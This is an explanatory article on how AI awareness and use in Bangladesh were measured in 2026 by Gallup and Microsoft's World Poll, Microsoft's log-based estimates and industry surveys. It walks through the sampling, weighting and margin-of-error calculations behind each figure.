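# The Gallup and Microsoft survey of AI awareness in Bangladesh

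## The finding and the terms needed to read it

In 2026 the American polling company Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, began asking people in more than 140 countries whether they had heard of artificial intelligence (AI), whether they used it and what they thought of it. In Bangladesh 64.2% did not know about AI, and 10.1% had used it. Of the 37 countries in the first batch of results, only Malawi, Afghanistan and Comoros ranked lower.

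The questions are part of the Gallup World Poll, a recurring survey that Gallup runs with a national sample in each country. Microsoft, a software company, sells its own AI products and publishes separate estimates of how many people use AI. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on public thinking about AI existed when Gallup began. Gallup plans to repeat the questions and compare the answers over time, but there are no earlier World Poll figures to compare with the 2026 percentages.

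Gallup released the first results on 22 September 2026. Its write-up, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), emphasized feelings, reporting that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the 37 countries, although use and trust varied widely. International coverage also focused on feelings. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) counted 34 countries in which more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI* (Gil, 2026) and *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (GZERO Media, 2026) contrasted American worry with the better mood elsewhere. The Bangladeshi percentages come from press reports that followed in November.

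### Not knowing, not using and using often

People who say they have never used AI may not know what it is, or they may know and not have tried it. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. Gallup Pakistan, which is not part of the American company Gallup, found that 15% of Pakistanis had used tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. CW Pakistan's *Only 15 Percent Of Pakistanis Have Used AI Tools* (2026) describes the other 85% as unaware of AI chatbots, but 85% is the share who had not used them. The unaware share cannot be larger than that and may be much smaller. For Bangladesh, the same mistake would raise the reported unaware share from 64.2% to 89.9%.

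Gallup asks about awareness and use separately. Its interviewers describe AI and ask whether the respondent has heard of it, and AI awareness is the share who say that they have, or that they know about it. Lau and Nugroho explain that respondents who have not heard of AI skip the questions on use and attitudes, so every user in the data is also counted as aware. If 64.2% of Bangladeshis did not know about AI, about 35.8% did. Subtracting the 10.1% who had used it leaves 25.7%, whom Gallup calls "aware nonusers". Roughly seven in ten Bangladeshis who knew about AI had therefore never used it. This calculation treats everyone outside the 64.2% as aware, though a few may have been unsure or declined to answer.

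The survey's opinion results also exclude people who are unaware of AI. Chalfant reports that majorities in 25 countries expect AI to improve their daily lives, but these are majorities of the adults who are aware of AI. That group is a little over a third of the adult population in Bangladesh, compared with nearly all of it in countries where almost everyone has heard of AI.

The 10.1% is an ever-use figure, the share of people who have used an AI tool at least once. It includes both a student who asks a chatbot for help every evening and a shopkeeper who tried one once last year. Regular use in Bangladesh therefore can't be higher than 10.1%, but it could be anywhere below that. Gallup asks users separately how often they use AI. While preparing that question, its researchers found that even "daily" was too coarse an answer, because people who use an AI tool once a day differed strongly,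 in their habits and their feelings about AI, from people who use one many times a day.

Microsoft (2026) measures use differently, as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It estimates this from anonymised software logs, with adjustments, whereas Gallup interviews people. For the first quarter of 2026, it estimated 27.5% in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 15.4% in the Global South. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 counts in Gallup's ever-use figure but not in Microsoft's estimate for that quarter. If the two measured the same people equally well, ever-use would be the higher number, since anyone who used a product during the quarter has used one at least once. Microsoft's exclusion of people over 64, who probably use AI less than others do, complicates the comparison a little because it raises Microsoft's share.

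### Generative AI, sampling frames and country medians

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request, such as when ChatGPT drafts a job application. Much other AI runs inside software that filters spam or picks the next video in a feed, and people rely on it daily without thinking of it as AI. In practice, Gallup's survey is mostly about generative AI. Lau and Nugroho report that people asked in trial interviews what AI meant to them generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. The final questionnaire describes AI by its most common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, and answering questions) and names specific tools, with examples suited to each country. Someone who scrolls through an AI-sorted feed every day but has never come across a chatbot may well be among the 64.2%.

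A sampling frame is the group from which a survey draws its respondents, and the survey's percentages apply only to that group. Telenor Asia, the Asian arm of a Norwegian telecoms group, drew only on internet users. Of the 1,000 Bangladeshis in its sample, 96% said that they used AI, according to Prothom Alo's *Mobile technology fuels AI adoption in Bangladesh*, but that figure does not apply to all Bangladeshis. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) interviewed 1,004 people in Bangladesh by telephone for its survey on attitudes to AI, according to its *2025 AI Survey Methodology*. A telephone survey can reach people who are offline, though not people without a phone. The Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics (BBS), the national statistics office, samples households, which can include people who have neither a phone nor the internet. One of its quarterly surveys covered 61,632 households,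 according to The Daily Star's *Nearly half of Bangladeshis remain offline*.

Reports that cover many countries often give a country median, the middle value when the countries stand in order of their figures. With 37 countries it is the figure for the nineteenth. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) gives an example from 25 countries: a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing at all. (That last answer is the nearest counterpart to Bangladesh's 64.2%, though Bangladesh was not one of the 25.)

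A median across countries counts each country once, whatever its population, so Comoros, with fewer than a million people, counts as much as Bangladesh. India was one of only two countries in Pew's sample where less than half the public had heard even a little about AI. It has well over a billion people but affects the median no more than Spain does. Weighting the countries by population would probably have shown considerably less awareness. The medians for different answers also need not add up to 100%. Pew's three add up to 95%, partly because the middle country for one answer is usually not the middle country for another.

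### Population and internet use in Bangladesh

Bangladesh had 169.8 million people at its latest census, in 2022, a total also given in Digi Bangla Tech's *49 percent of citizens using the internet*. About 28.6% of them were under 15, which leaves roughly 121 million aged 15 and over. Gallup's percentages apply to the smaller number because the World Poll interviews people from the age of 15. Based on the 2022 population, the 64.2% who did not know about AI would be about 78 million people, alongside about 31 million aware nonusers and about 12 million people who had used AI at least once. The population has grown since then, so the counts for 2026 would be somewhat higher.

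The latest official figures show that 53.4% of individuals in Bangladesh use the internet. They come from the BBS survey of access to information and communication technology (ICT) for the fiscal year 2024–25 (Hasan, *Rural areas lag behind as digital divide persists*), which the bureau presented on 16 April 2026 (The Business Standard, *Copy-paste most common ICT skill among users, says BBS survey*). The share is 75.7% in towns and cities and 43.6% in rural areas, a gap that *Deep digital divide persists across Bangladesh* (The Financial Express, 2026) links to cost and limited infrastructure. The national share is closer to the rural one because about seven in ten Bangladeshis live in the countryside.

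Mobile phones and electricity are much more widespread than internet access. In the same survey, 88.4% of individuals used a mobile phone, though only 64.4% owned one, and 98.5% of households had electricity, according to *Bangladesh achieves near-universal digital connectivity*, a report from the state news agency BSS. The Business Standard reports that only 11.3% of people use a computer.

The bureau's quarterly survey produced a lower figure, with 48.9% of people aged five and over using the internet by the end of September 2025, The Daily Star reported that year. This figure was published before the 53.4% but covers a later period. Internet use is unlikely to have dropped by more than four percentage points within months, so the difference probably comes from how the bureau ran the two surveys. By either figure, about half the country was offline in 2025.

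## Other figures on AI use in Bangladesh, 2024 to 2026

Before Gallup's figures appeared, the Bangladeshi press reported two surveys that suggested AI use was already common. A telecoms company found that nearly all the internet users in its sample used AI, and an insurance company found that more than half of the employees in its sample did. Microsoft's estimates were far lower, below 8% of people of working age. The two surveys covered people who were online or in paid jobs, while Microsoft tried to estimate use among everyone of working age, including those offline.

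### Internet users and employees

Telenor Asia's *Digital Lives Decoded* reports cover how people use mobile phones and, more recently, AI. In the 2025 edition for Bangladesh, published that December, 96% of the 1,000 internet users surveyed said they used AI, up from 88% in 2024. Nearly six in ten used some form of it every day. Use at work rose faster than use overall, from 44% to 62%.

These percentages depend heavily on what counted as AI. The Daily Star's *90% people use AI in some form, 44% at work* describes an earlier edition, almost certainly the 2024 one, since the workplace figures match. About 90% of respondents said they used AI "in some way or form". Social media was the most common use (48%), followed by work (44%), entertainment (39%) and daily activities (30%). About a fifth used it for each of finance, health and fitness, travel and online shopping. Since social media ranked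 first, many respondents may have been thinking of photo filters or recommended videos rather than chatbots.

Telenor Asia still defined AI broadly in 2025. Digibangla Tech's *AI Use Rises to 96% Among Bangladeshi Internet Users* (2025) lists smart home management, health monitoring and voice assistants among the AI features that respondents used. Someone who sets an alarm by talking to a phone could count as an AI user under that definition, but might tell Gallup, which described AI more narrowly, that they had never used it.

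The Daily Star describes respondents to the earlier survey as "digitally connected" people aged 16 to 64, but the newspapers did not report how Telenor Asia recruited them. Companies often run such surveys through online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires and tend to be more comfortable with technology than the average internet user. If Telenor Asia did this, 96% is probably too high even for Bangladeshis who are online.

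Men probably outnumbered women in the earlier sample. Almost half of the men had used AI at work, compared with 37% of the women and 44% of all respondents, which implies that men made up roughly 60% to 70% of the sample. That may reflect who is online in Bangladesh, but it also makes the sample less representative of the adult population.

The rise from 88% to 96% looks too large to be chance. For random samples of 1,000, the margin of error would be about two percentage points for the first figure and one for the second. But this comparison assumes that Telenor Asia recruited people the same way and asked the same question in both years. Without those details, it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from new users rather than a different sample or a longer list of examples.

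Telenor also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells mobile connections and its report presents the mobile phone as the main route to AI. That isn't a reason to dismiss the results. Jon Omund Revhaug, the head of Telenor Asia, warned when the report came out that people without internet access or digital skills risked being left behind. Some coverage applied the survey's findings about internet users to the whole population. Digibangla Tech, for example, reported that six in ten "people in Bangladesh" used AI every day, which would be about 100 million people.

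bdnews24.com's *MetLife study highlights surging workplace AI use, financial stress* (2026) reports on the insurance company MetLife's second Employee Benefits Trends Study for Bangladesh, released on 2 November 2026. MetLife surveyed 583 employees and 126 employers. It found that 55% of the employees used AI in their daily work and that 91%, presumably of those users, reported a positive effect. Among the employers, 58% encouraged or enabled AI use.

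bdnews24.com reported that employees were adopting AI much faster than their employers expected, but none of the published percentages measures employers' expectations. The news agency also did not report how MetLife chose its respondents. A study of employee benefits probably concentrates on firms that offer them, and most working Bangladeshis are farmers, day labourers, self-employed or otherwise outside such firms. MetLife's 55% is close to Telenor Asia's 62% for use at work, perhaps because both companies mostly reached people with office jobs and good internet connections.

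### How Microsoft turns Windows logs into a national percentage

Microsoft's researchers set out their method in a technical paper by Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Diffusion*. The usage estimate, which they call "AI User Share", is roughly the product of three numbers:

usage estimate = share of Microsoft users who use AI × access to desktop devices × adjustment for mobile use

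The first number comes from anonymised logs, mostly from Windows computers and tablets. The logs record whether a user visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Meta.ai. The list includes services made mainly for Russia, China and South Korea, but none made for Bangladesh. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), anyone who visits once counts as a user. The estimate, like Gallup's ever-use figure, therefore does not separate occasional users from frequent ones.

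Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, counting all the activity it tracks and not only AI use. This tends to raise the estimate of AI use. Misra and colleagues reason that such people may do most of their browsing on another device, so counting them as non-users would make AI use look rarer than it is.

Windows users can also refuse to share this data. In countries where the rate of agreement is above the global average, Microsoft uses the country's own figure for AI use. Elsewhere it mixes in the global average for AI use, which gets more weight the fewer users agree. If a country's rate of agreement is half the average, the two figures get equal weight. This makes estimates based on little data more stable, but it also raises the estimates for countries with little AI use towards the global average.

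The second number allows for people who have no computer. Microsoft counts the Windows devices active in a country each month and divides by Windows' share of the market, which gives an estimate of all PCs and tablets. Dividing by the working-age population then gives the number of devices per person. Misra and colleagues convert this ratio to a scale:

access to desktop devices = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

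The country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The result is an index, not the share of people who have a computer, so a country where only 2% of people had one would still get at least 0.1. Misra and colleagues added this minimum because they thought estimates for the poorest countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. It probably matters for Bangladesh, where only about one person in nine uses a computer.

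In the last step, Microsoft estimates mobile use by multiplying its desktop estimate by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic, which the web analytics company StatCounter publishes. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the average for the country's region, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. It then adds the desktop and mobile estimates and subtracts the people it expects to be in both groups.

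For example, suppose that 20% of a country's Microsoft users visited an AI tool and that the country's score for desktop access is 0.15. The desktop estimate is 20% × 0.15, or 3% of the working-age population. If mobile traffic is one and a half times desktop traffic, the mobile estimate is 4.5%. Microsoft assumes that using AI on a computer makes a person no more or less likely to use it on a phone, so the expected share who use it on both is 3% of 4.5%, a little over 0.1%. Adding the two estimates and subtracting this overlap gives a final estimate of about 7.4%.

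In reality, people who use AI on a computer are more likely than others to also use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and say it could cause a slight overestimate, but the effect could be fairly large for a country with low use. If everyone who used AI on a computer in the invented country also used it on a phone, the correct total would be 4.5%, not 7.4%.

Multiplying the usage estimate by the World Bank's figure for the working-age population gives the number of users. Microsoft's later reports describe the estimate as also adjusted for internet access, but that is not one of the three numbers in the published formula. In a separate calculation, Misra and colleagues divide the usage estimate by the share of people online to get AI use among internet users.

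### Bangladesh in Microsoft's estimates

Misra and colleagues put AI use in Bangladesh at 6.47% of the working-age population. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, Microsoft rounded this to 6.5% for the first half of 2025 and estimated 7.1% for the second half. Microsoft raised the figure to 7.8% in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, published that May.

| Period | Bangladesh | Global South | World |
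|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 6.5% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 7.1% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 7.8% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | not in news reports | 16.2% | 18.8% |

The estimates for the second quarter came out on 21 September 2026, a day before Gallup's first results. They covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the world and regional averages, but no figure for Bangladesh, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). If use in Bangladesh grew at the same rate as in the Global South, it would have reached about 8.2%.

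Bangladesh's estimate rose by about a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, a slightly larger relative increase than the world's. Because Bangladesh started so low, its gap with the world figure still widened from 8.6 to 10 percentage points. Only 19 economies had a lower figure in the first quarter. Within South Asia, Microsoft's estimates for India (17.6%), Nepal (14.2%) and Pakistan (11.4%) were well above Bangladesh's, while Sri Lanka's (7.3%) was slightly below it.

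Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the average for a group of neighbouring countries. Malawi, Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique all have a figure of 10.9% for the first quarter of 2026. Malawi's figure is higher than Bangladesh's, but it is therefore not good evidence that Malawians use AI more than Bangladeshis do. Bangladesh has enough Windows traffic for its own estimate.

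Misra and colleagues estimate that 14.3% of Bangladesh's internet users used AI, compared with 20.1% in India, 21.6% in Nepal and 33.5% in Pakistan. They argue that the main obstacle to AI use in poorly connected countries is lack of internet access, not lack of demand. As evidence, they report that AI use among internet users averaged 23% in the 15 countries with the lowest internet access and 20% in the other countries for which they have separate estimates. Bangladesh is below both averages, so something besides low internet access may be holding back AI use there.

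It would be a mistake to lean too heavily on the percentages for internet users, however.

In the same table, Burundi is at 55%, far above the United States or France, because Misra and colleagues divided an East African average by Burundi's very small share of people online. The minimum score for desktop access could also raise the results for countries with few computers and internet users.

Microsoft's 14.3% is also far below Telenor Asia's results, although both describe Bangladeshi internet users at about the same time. Part of the gap must come from definitions, since Telenor Asia accepted almost any use of AI and Microsoft counts visits to 19 tools. Telenor Asia may also have reached unusually keen internet users, and Microsoft may have missed much of the AI use on phones.

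### Phone use and other weak points

For Bangladesh, the most serious weakness in Microsoft's method is that it estimates phone use without observing it. Nearly nine in ten Bangladeshis use a mobile phone, so the logs come from a small minority, and everyone else's behaviour is largely assumed. Microsoft assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same proportion as internet traffic in general, which Misra and colleagues concede is difficult to check.

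Microsoft's estimate could be too high or too low. Bangladeshis with computers are more likely to be students or office workers, who have more reasons to use a chatbot than most people who have only a phone, and this would make the estimate too high. But someone who uses an AI assistant inside a messaging app may never visit an AI site on a computer, so the estimate would be too low for a country where many people started using AI that way. Shared computers add to the uncertainty because Microsoft counts devices, not people.

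Misra and colleagues checked their results against Google searches for "ChatGPT" and found strong interest in several developing countries, including Sri Lanka, Nepal and Pakistan. They take this as support for their method. But Microsoft's own estimate of AI use in Sri Lanka in the first half of 2025 was only 6.2%, below Bangladesh's. People there may search for ChatGPT without using it much, or Microsoft may underestimate use in countries where most people go online by phone.

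The trend is probably more reliable than the level. Misra and colleagues note that scaling up the figures to account for phones does not change the trend on desktop computers. The rise from 6.5% to 7.8% is therefore reasonable evidence that AI use grew among Bangladeshis with computers, even if the true national share was several points higher or lower.

None of these sources measured awareness of AI across the whole population. Telenor Asia surveyed people who were already online, and MetLife surveyed employees and employers. Microsoft's logs record visits to AI tools, so they cannot distinguish nonusers who have heard of AI from those who have not.

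## How Gallup wrote the questions and drew its samples, 2025 to 2026

To measure awareness of AI across a whole population, Gallup had to write questions that worked both for people who use chatbots all day and for people who have never heard of them. It also had to reach people who are offline, which in Bangladesh almost certainly meant sending interviewers to their homes, as Gallup had done there in 2023 and 2025.

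### Testing the draft questions

Gallup tested its draft questionnaire in cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer asks someone how they understood each question and reached their answer. These interviews are used to find wording that people misread, which doesn't require a large or representative sample. In November and December 2025, local interviewers spoke to 48 people, both users and nonusers of AI, in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

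That was a fairly small test for a survey of more than 140 countries. Gallup had tested new questions for the World Poll's section on safety and risk with 90 people in eight countries, according to the *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that runs that section with Gallup. Neither test included Bangladesh.

Participants mostly took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general, including other tools. Gallup then tried several definitions. An abstract one, that AI "enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking", confused people more than it helped them. The final definition lists common uses and names particular tools.

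Gallup chose the tools to suit each country, so the question differs slightly between countries. This choice could raise a country's awareness figure if the list includes the one chatbot people have come across, or lower it if the tools are badly chosen. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will examine whether the definition produces comparable answers across countries, which 48 interviews could not show.

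Gallup also split the answer "daily" into finer categories because it had proved too broad. The change matters more in countries with many heavy users than in Bangladesh.

The question about feelings changed the most. The draft asked whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. It drew more thoughtful responses than the other general opinion questions, but many people would not choose between the two. One participant in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African businessman was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was uneasy about jobs and afraid of how much AI knew about people. Some participants distinguished between their own prospects and other people's, or between AI as it is now and what it might become.

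Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes/no questions on whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on, so a respondent can now report both happiness and worry. Most World Poll questions already have yes/no answers, which Gallup prefers because people in different cultures use rating scales differently, according to its *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026). But yes/no answers don't record how strong a feeling is, so someone who is mostly hopeful and slightly worried may give the same answers as someone who is mostly worried and slightly hopeful.

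Gallup also wanted to know whether aware nonusers could answer opinion questions sensibly. Many could, including one in India who explained that AI tools improve when developers give them more training data. Gallup therefore kept the opinion questions for this group but planned to monitor how well its members understood them during the main survey. I would not expect everyone who has only heard of AI to know that much, and in Bangladesh aware nonusers outnumber users by more than two to one.

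### The awareness question and the skip

Respondents who say they have not heard of AI skip the questions on use and attitudes. This spares them from giving opinions on something they don't know about and lets Gallup track how awareness spreads.

Because of the skip, mistaken answers to the awareness question also affect the figures for use. Suppose that Gallup interviewed 1,000 people and 642 said they had not heard of AI. If 20 of those 642 had used a chatbot without realizing that it fit the description, interviewers would not have asked them about using AI. Gallup would report that 10.1% had used AI when the correct figure was 12.1%.

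With 1,000 interviews, only about 358 Bangladeshis would have answered the attitude questions, and about 100 would have answered the questions for AI users. Any percentage for Bangladeshi users alone, such as the share who use AI every day, would be very imprecise.

Different wording could also have produced a different awareness figure. In Pew Research Center's survey, someone who vaguely remembered the term could answer that they had heard "a little". Gallup's question, as Lau and Nugroho describe it, only separates people who are aware of AI from those who are not, so someone with a faint memory of the term has to decide whether that counts as awareness.

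### Choosing people to interview

The World Poll covers civilians aged 15 and over who live in households. In 2025 Gallup interviewed 1,000 people in Bangladesh face to face in Bangla between 2 August and 9 September, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. Gallup's *World Poll Dataset Details* (2025) also lists 1,000 face-to-face interviews in Bangla for 2023, held between 5 August and 18 September.

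Gallup publishes these details in its *Country Data Set Details*, but the latest edition, from February 2026, is too early to cover the 2026 survey. The sample was probably about 1,000 people, Gallup's usual number. The interviews probably took place earlier in the year than before, because Gallup released the first results on 22 September and needed time to check and weight the data.

Gallup first groups a country's areas by geography or population size, then selects areas from each group. Where it has detailed population figures, an area's chance of selection is proportional to its population. Gallup can probably do this in Bangladesh, which held a census in 2022. Interviewers then complete a fixed number of interviews, either eight or ten, in each of 100 to 125 small areas, or clusters.

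Because the number of households visited in each village is fixed, households in large and small villages have about the same overall chance of selection. A village with 2,000 households is twice as likely to enter the sample as one with 1,000, but each of its households is then half as likely to get a visit.

In each cluster, a supervisor picks a starting address. The interviewer stands with their back to the entrance, turns right and goes to the third household along, then every third household after that. A household must have its own cooking facilities, so several families in one building can count as separate households. Interviewers try each household up to three times before replacing it.

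Once someone agrees to take part, the interviewer lists everyone in the household aged 15 or over, and a computer selects one of them at random. Without this step, the sample would contain too many people who are at home during the day. If the selected person refuses or remains unavailable, the interviewer must go to another household rather than question a relative.

This procedure can reach people with no phone or internet connection, whom Telenor Asia's survey left out. But Gallup excludes dormitories, barracks and other group housing, which in Bangladesh would include university halls. Students there are probably more likely than most people to know about AI, so leaving them out may lower the awareness figure slightly.

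Gallup's general rules also allow it to leave out places that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. This could exclude some of Bangladesh's many river islands, but Gallup listed no exclusions for the country in 2023 or 2025.

Some people also refuse or are never at home. The median response rate in 2025 was 65% across five South Asian countries, including Bangladesh, compared with 3% for telephone interviews in northern and western Europe. At that rate, about a third of the intended sample is still not interviewed. If people who work long hours away from home are both harder to reach and more likely to have heard of AI, the survey will understate awareness.

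### Weighting the answers

After the interviews, Gallup weights each respondent's answers, so that some count for more than others. The first adjustment corrects for unequal chances of selection. If Gallup selects her household, a woman who lives alone is certain to be chosen for the interview, whereas a woman who lives with three other people aged 15 or over has a one-in-four chance. Gallup therefore gives the second woman four times the weight of the first, other things being equal.

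Gallup then adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population by gender and age and, where it has reliable data, by education or socioeconomic status. Education probably matters most for AI awareness. If well-educated people were overrepresented in the Bangladeshi sample and Gallup adjusted only for age and gender, the awareness figure would be too high.

Weighting reduces bias but makes the results less precise, because a few heavily weighted respondents can have a large effect. Gallup measures this loss of precision with a design effect, the factor by which the sampling variance increases. The design effect from weighting is 1 if every respondent has the same weight, and 1.25 if half have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5.

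For Bangladesh, the design effect was 1.23 in 2023 and 1.93 in 2025. The 2025 figure means that 1,000 weighted interviews were about as informative as 518 interviews in a simple random sample.

### The margin of error

The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the survey percentage written as a proportion and n is the number of interviews. If Gallup repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within this distance of the true figure, assuming chance was the only source of error.

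For the 64.2% who did not know about AI, p × (1 − p) is 0.642 × 0.358, or about 0.23. With 1,000 interviews and no design effect, the margin of error is 3.0 percentage points for that figure and 1.9 points for the 10.1% who had used AI. The 2025 design effect of 1.93 increases these margins to 4.1 and 2.6 points.

Even those margins are probably too small. Gallup's published design effects account for weighting but not for clustering, according to its notes to the country tables. Neighbours tend to have similar schooling, incomes and internet access, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten scattered across the country.

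Lloyd's Register Foundation gives a formula for this additional effect:

design effect from clustering = 1 + (interviews per cluster − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the answers are within a cluster. It is 0 when neighbours' answers are no more alike than strangers' and 1 when everyone in a cluster gives the same answer. The foundation's example uses ten interviews per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9. Multiplying this by the 1.93 from weighting gives about 3.67.

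| Assumptions, with 1,000 interviews | Design effect | Margin for 64.2% unaware | Margin for 10.1% who had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1.00 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Weighting as in 2023 | 1.23 | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Weighting as in 2025 | 1.93 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Weighting as in 2025, plus clustering | 3.67 | 5.7 points | 3.6 points |

The last row is the most realistic, although its correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration and the true value for AI awareness in Bangladesh could be higher or lower. On those assumptions, between 58.5% and 69.9% of Bangladeshis did not know about AI, and between 6.5% and 13.7% had used it. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the finding that most people did not know about AI, but the ranges are too wide for the decimal places in 64.2% and 10.1% to mean much.

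Small changes will also be hard to detect when Gallup repeats the survey. Both the old and the new figure will have a margin of error, so the margin for the difference between them is larger, about eight percentage points for awareness and five for use if the samples are similar. A fall in the unaware share from 64% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

### Errors from wording and recognition

The calculation also assumes that respondents understood the questions and answered them accurately. Gallup warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add error or bias to a poll.

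One translator puts each new question into the local language, and an independent reviewer who knows survey methods checks the translation. Interviewers must read the translated script as written, which keeps the interviews consistent but means an awkward phrase would affect all of them. The formal Bangla term for AI, *kritrim buddhimatta*, may be unfamiliar to someone who knows the English abbreviation or has heard of ChatGPT. Naming familiar tools should reduce this problem if the translators and local teams chose them well.

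Test interviews in Bangladesh could have shown whether they did. India was the closest of the four test countries, and some Indians speak Bengali, but Lau and Nugroho don't say which languages the interviewers used. Their published lessons are about people who use AI or at least know of it. Lau and Nugroho don't describe how people who had never heard of AI dealt with the awareness question, and those people are the majority in Bangladesh.

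Many people also use AI without realising it. An expert group at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends that household surveys ask only about conscious use, and about specific activities rather than AI in general. Gallup's final definition largely takes the same approach, which makes the questions easier to answer. But the results leave out people who, for example, mistake an AI-written answer in a search engine for an ordinary result.

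American data give some idea of how often people meet AI outside a chatbot. In Ipsos' *Topline & Methodology* (2026), only 39% of people who had used Google's Gemini in the past week said they had typed a question into the Gemini site or app. They could also answer that they had seen an AI-generated summary at the top of ordinary Google Search results. People who chose that answer had already said they used Gemini, so they recognised the summaries as AI. Others presumably see such summaries without recognising them. The 10.1% for Bangladesh is best read as the share who knew they had used AI, and the share who had used it in any form is probably higher.

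The awareness figure could instead be too high. Some people say they have heard of something because they don't want to seem uninformed, and they may be more likely to do so when an interviewer is sitting in their home. A description that mentions writing text and answering questions could also sound familiar to someone who has never come across AI. If many respondents claimed awareness for either reason, the true unaware share would be above 64.2%.

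Interviewers have a reason to prefer a "no" to the awareness question, because it shortens a face-to-face World Poll interview, which lasts about an hour. Gallup requires its local partners to check some interviews by sending a supervisor along, contacting respondents again or listening to recordings, and its regional directors compare results between interviewers. These checks would probably expose someone who recorded far more noes than their colleagues, but would be less likely to catch a mild tendency toward "no" that a whole team shared.

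It's hard to say which of these errors is largest, or whether they roughly cancel out. But to bring the unaware share down to 50%, more than a fifth of the people who said they had not heard of AI must in fact have heard of it. That seems like a lot for a translation problem alone to explain, especially if the interviewers named tools that people knew.

### Microsoft's role

Lau and Nugroho don't say whether Microsoft paid for the AI survey, helped choose the questions or saw the results before publication. Gallup states that it is "entirely responsible for the management, design and control" of the World Poll. That statement covers the poll as a whole and doesn't rule out a partner suggesting topics or commenting on wording.

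The World Risk Poll is an example of how such a partnership can work. Lloyd's Register Foundation and Gallup developed the questions together, with help from an advisory group, and the foundation's research priorities influenced which questions they kept. Gallup ran the test interviews, recommended changes, and followed its usual procedures for sampling, fieldwork and weighting. If Microsoft has a similar role, it could have influenced what the survey covers, and perhaps which AI tools the interviewers name, but not which Bangladeshi households they visit.

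Lloyd's Register Foundation plans to publish the individual answers from its 2025 survey, whereas Gallup normally offers World Poll data through a subscription service. Lau and Nugroho do not announce a public release of the individual answers on AI. Outside researchers could use those answers, and the cluster each one came from, to calculate the margin of error for Bangladesh without using a correlation from an example.

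## The first results from 37 countries, September 2026

Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of the first 37 countries between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The country medians were 81% for awareness of AI and 43% for having ever used it. Bangladesh, at about 36% and 10%, had less than half the median awareness and less than a quarter of the median use. (Pew Research Center's separate survey, which Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported five days before Gallup's release, also happened to cover 37 countries.)

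### The adoption ladder

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Gallup's description of an "adoption ladder", which runs from awareness to having ever used AI and then to using it more often. The first two steps come in that order partly because Gallup asks only aware people whether they use AI. Gallup also interviewed each person only once, so the data can't show who is moving up the ladder, as the image suggests people do, and who has stopped using AI.

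The ladder still helps show where countries differ. Antipov (2026), in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, gives all three figures for Singapore, where awareness is highest, and Malawi, where it is lowest. RedUSERS's *La IA despierta más optimismo que pesimismo* (2026) adds partial figures for three Latin American countries. The fourth column below divides ever-use by awareness, and a dash marks a figure missing from the news reports.

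| Country | Aware of AI | Ever used AI | Share of aware people who had used it | Use AI daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96% | 79% | 82% | 46% |
| Brazil | 81% | – | – | 19% |
| Ecuador | 57% | – | – | 21% |
| Colombia | 57% | – | – | 17% |
| Bangladesh | 36% | 10% | 28% | – |
| Malawi | 12% | 3% | 25% | 1% |

The share of people who knew about AI was about three times as high in Bangladesh as in Malawi, and so was the share who had tried it. Among those who knew about AI, roughly the same share had tried it in both countries, so nearly all of the gap in use corresponds to the gap in awareness.

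Singaporeans were 2.7 times as likely as Bangladeshis to know about AI, and those who knew about it were 2.9 times as likely to have tried it, so the share who had ever used it was nearly eight times as high. If awareness in Bangladesh rose to Singapore's 96% and the same 28% of aware people tried AI, the share who had ever used it would reach only 27%, well short of the median. Even that is probably too high, because people who haven't heard of AI are presumably less likely to be online.

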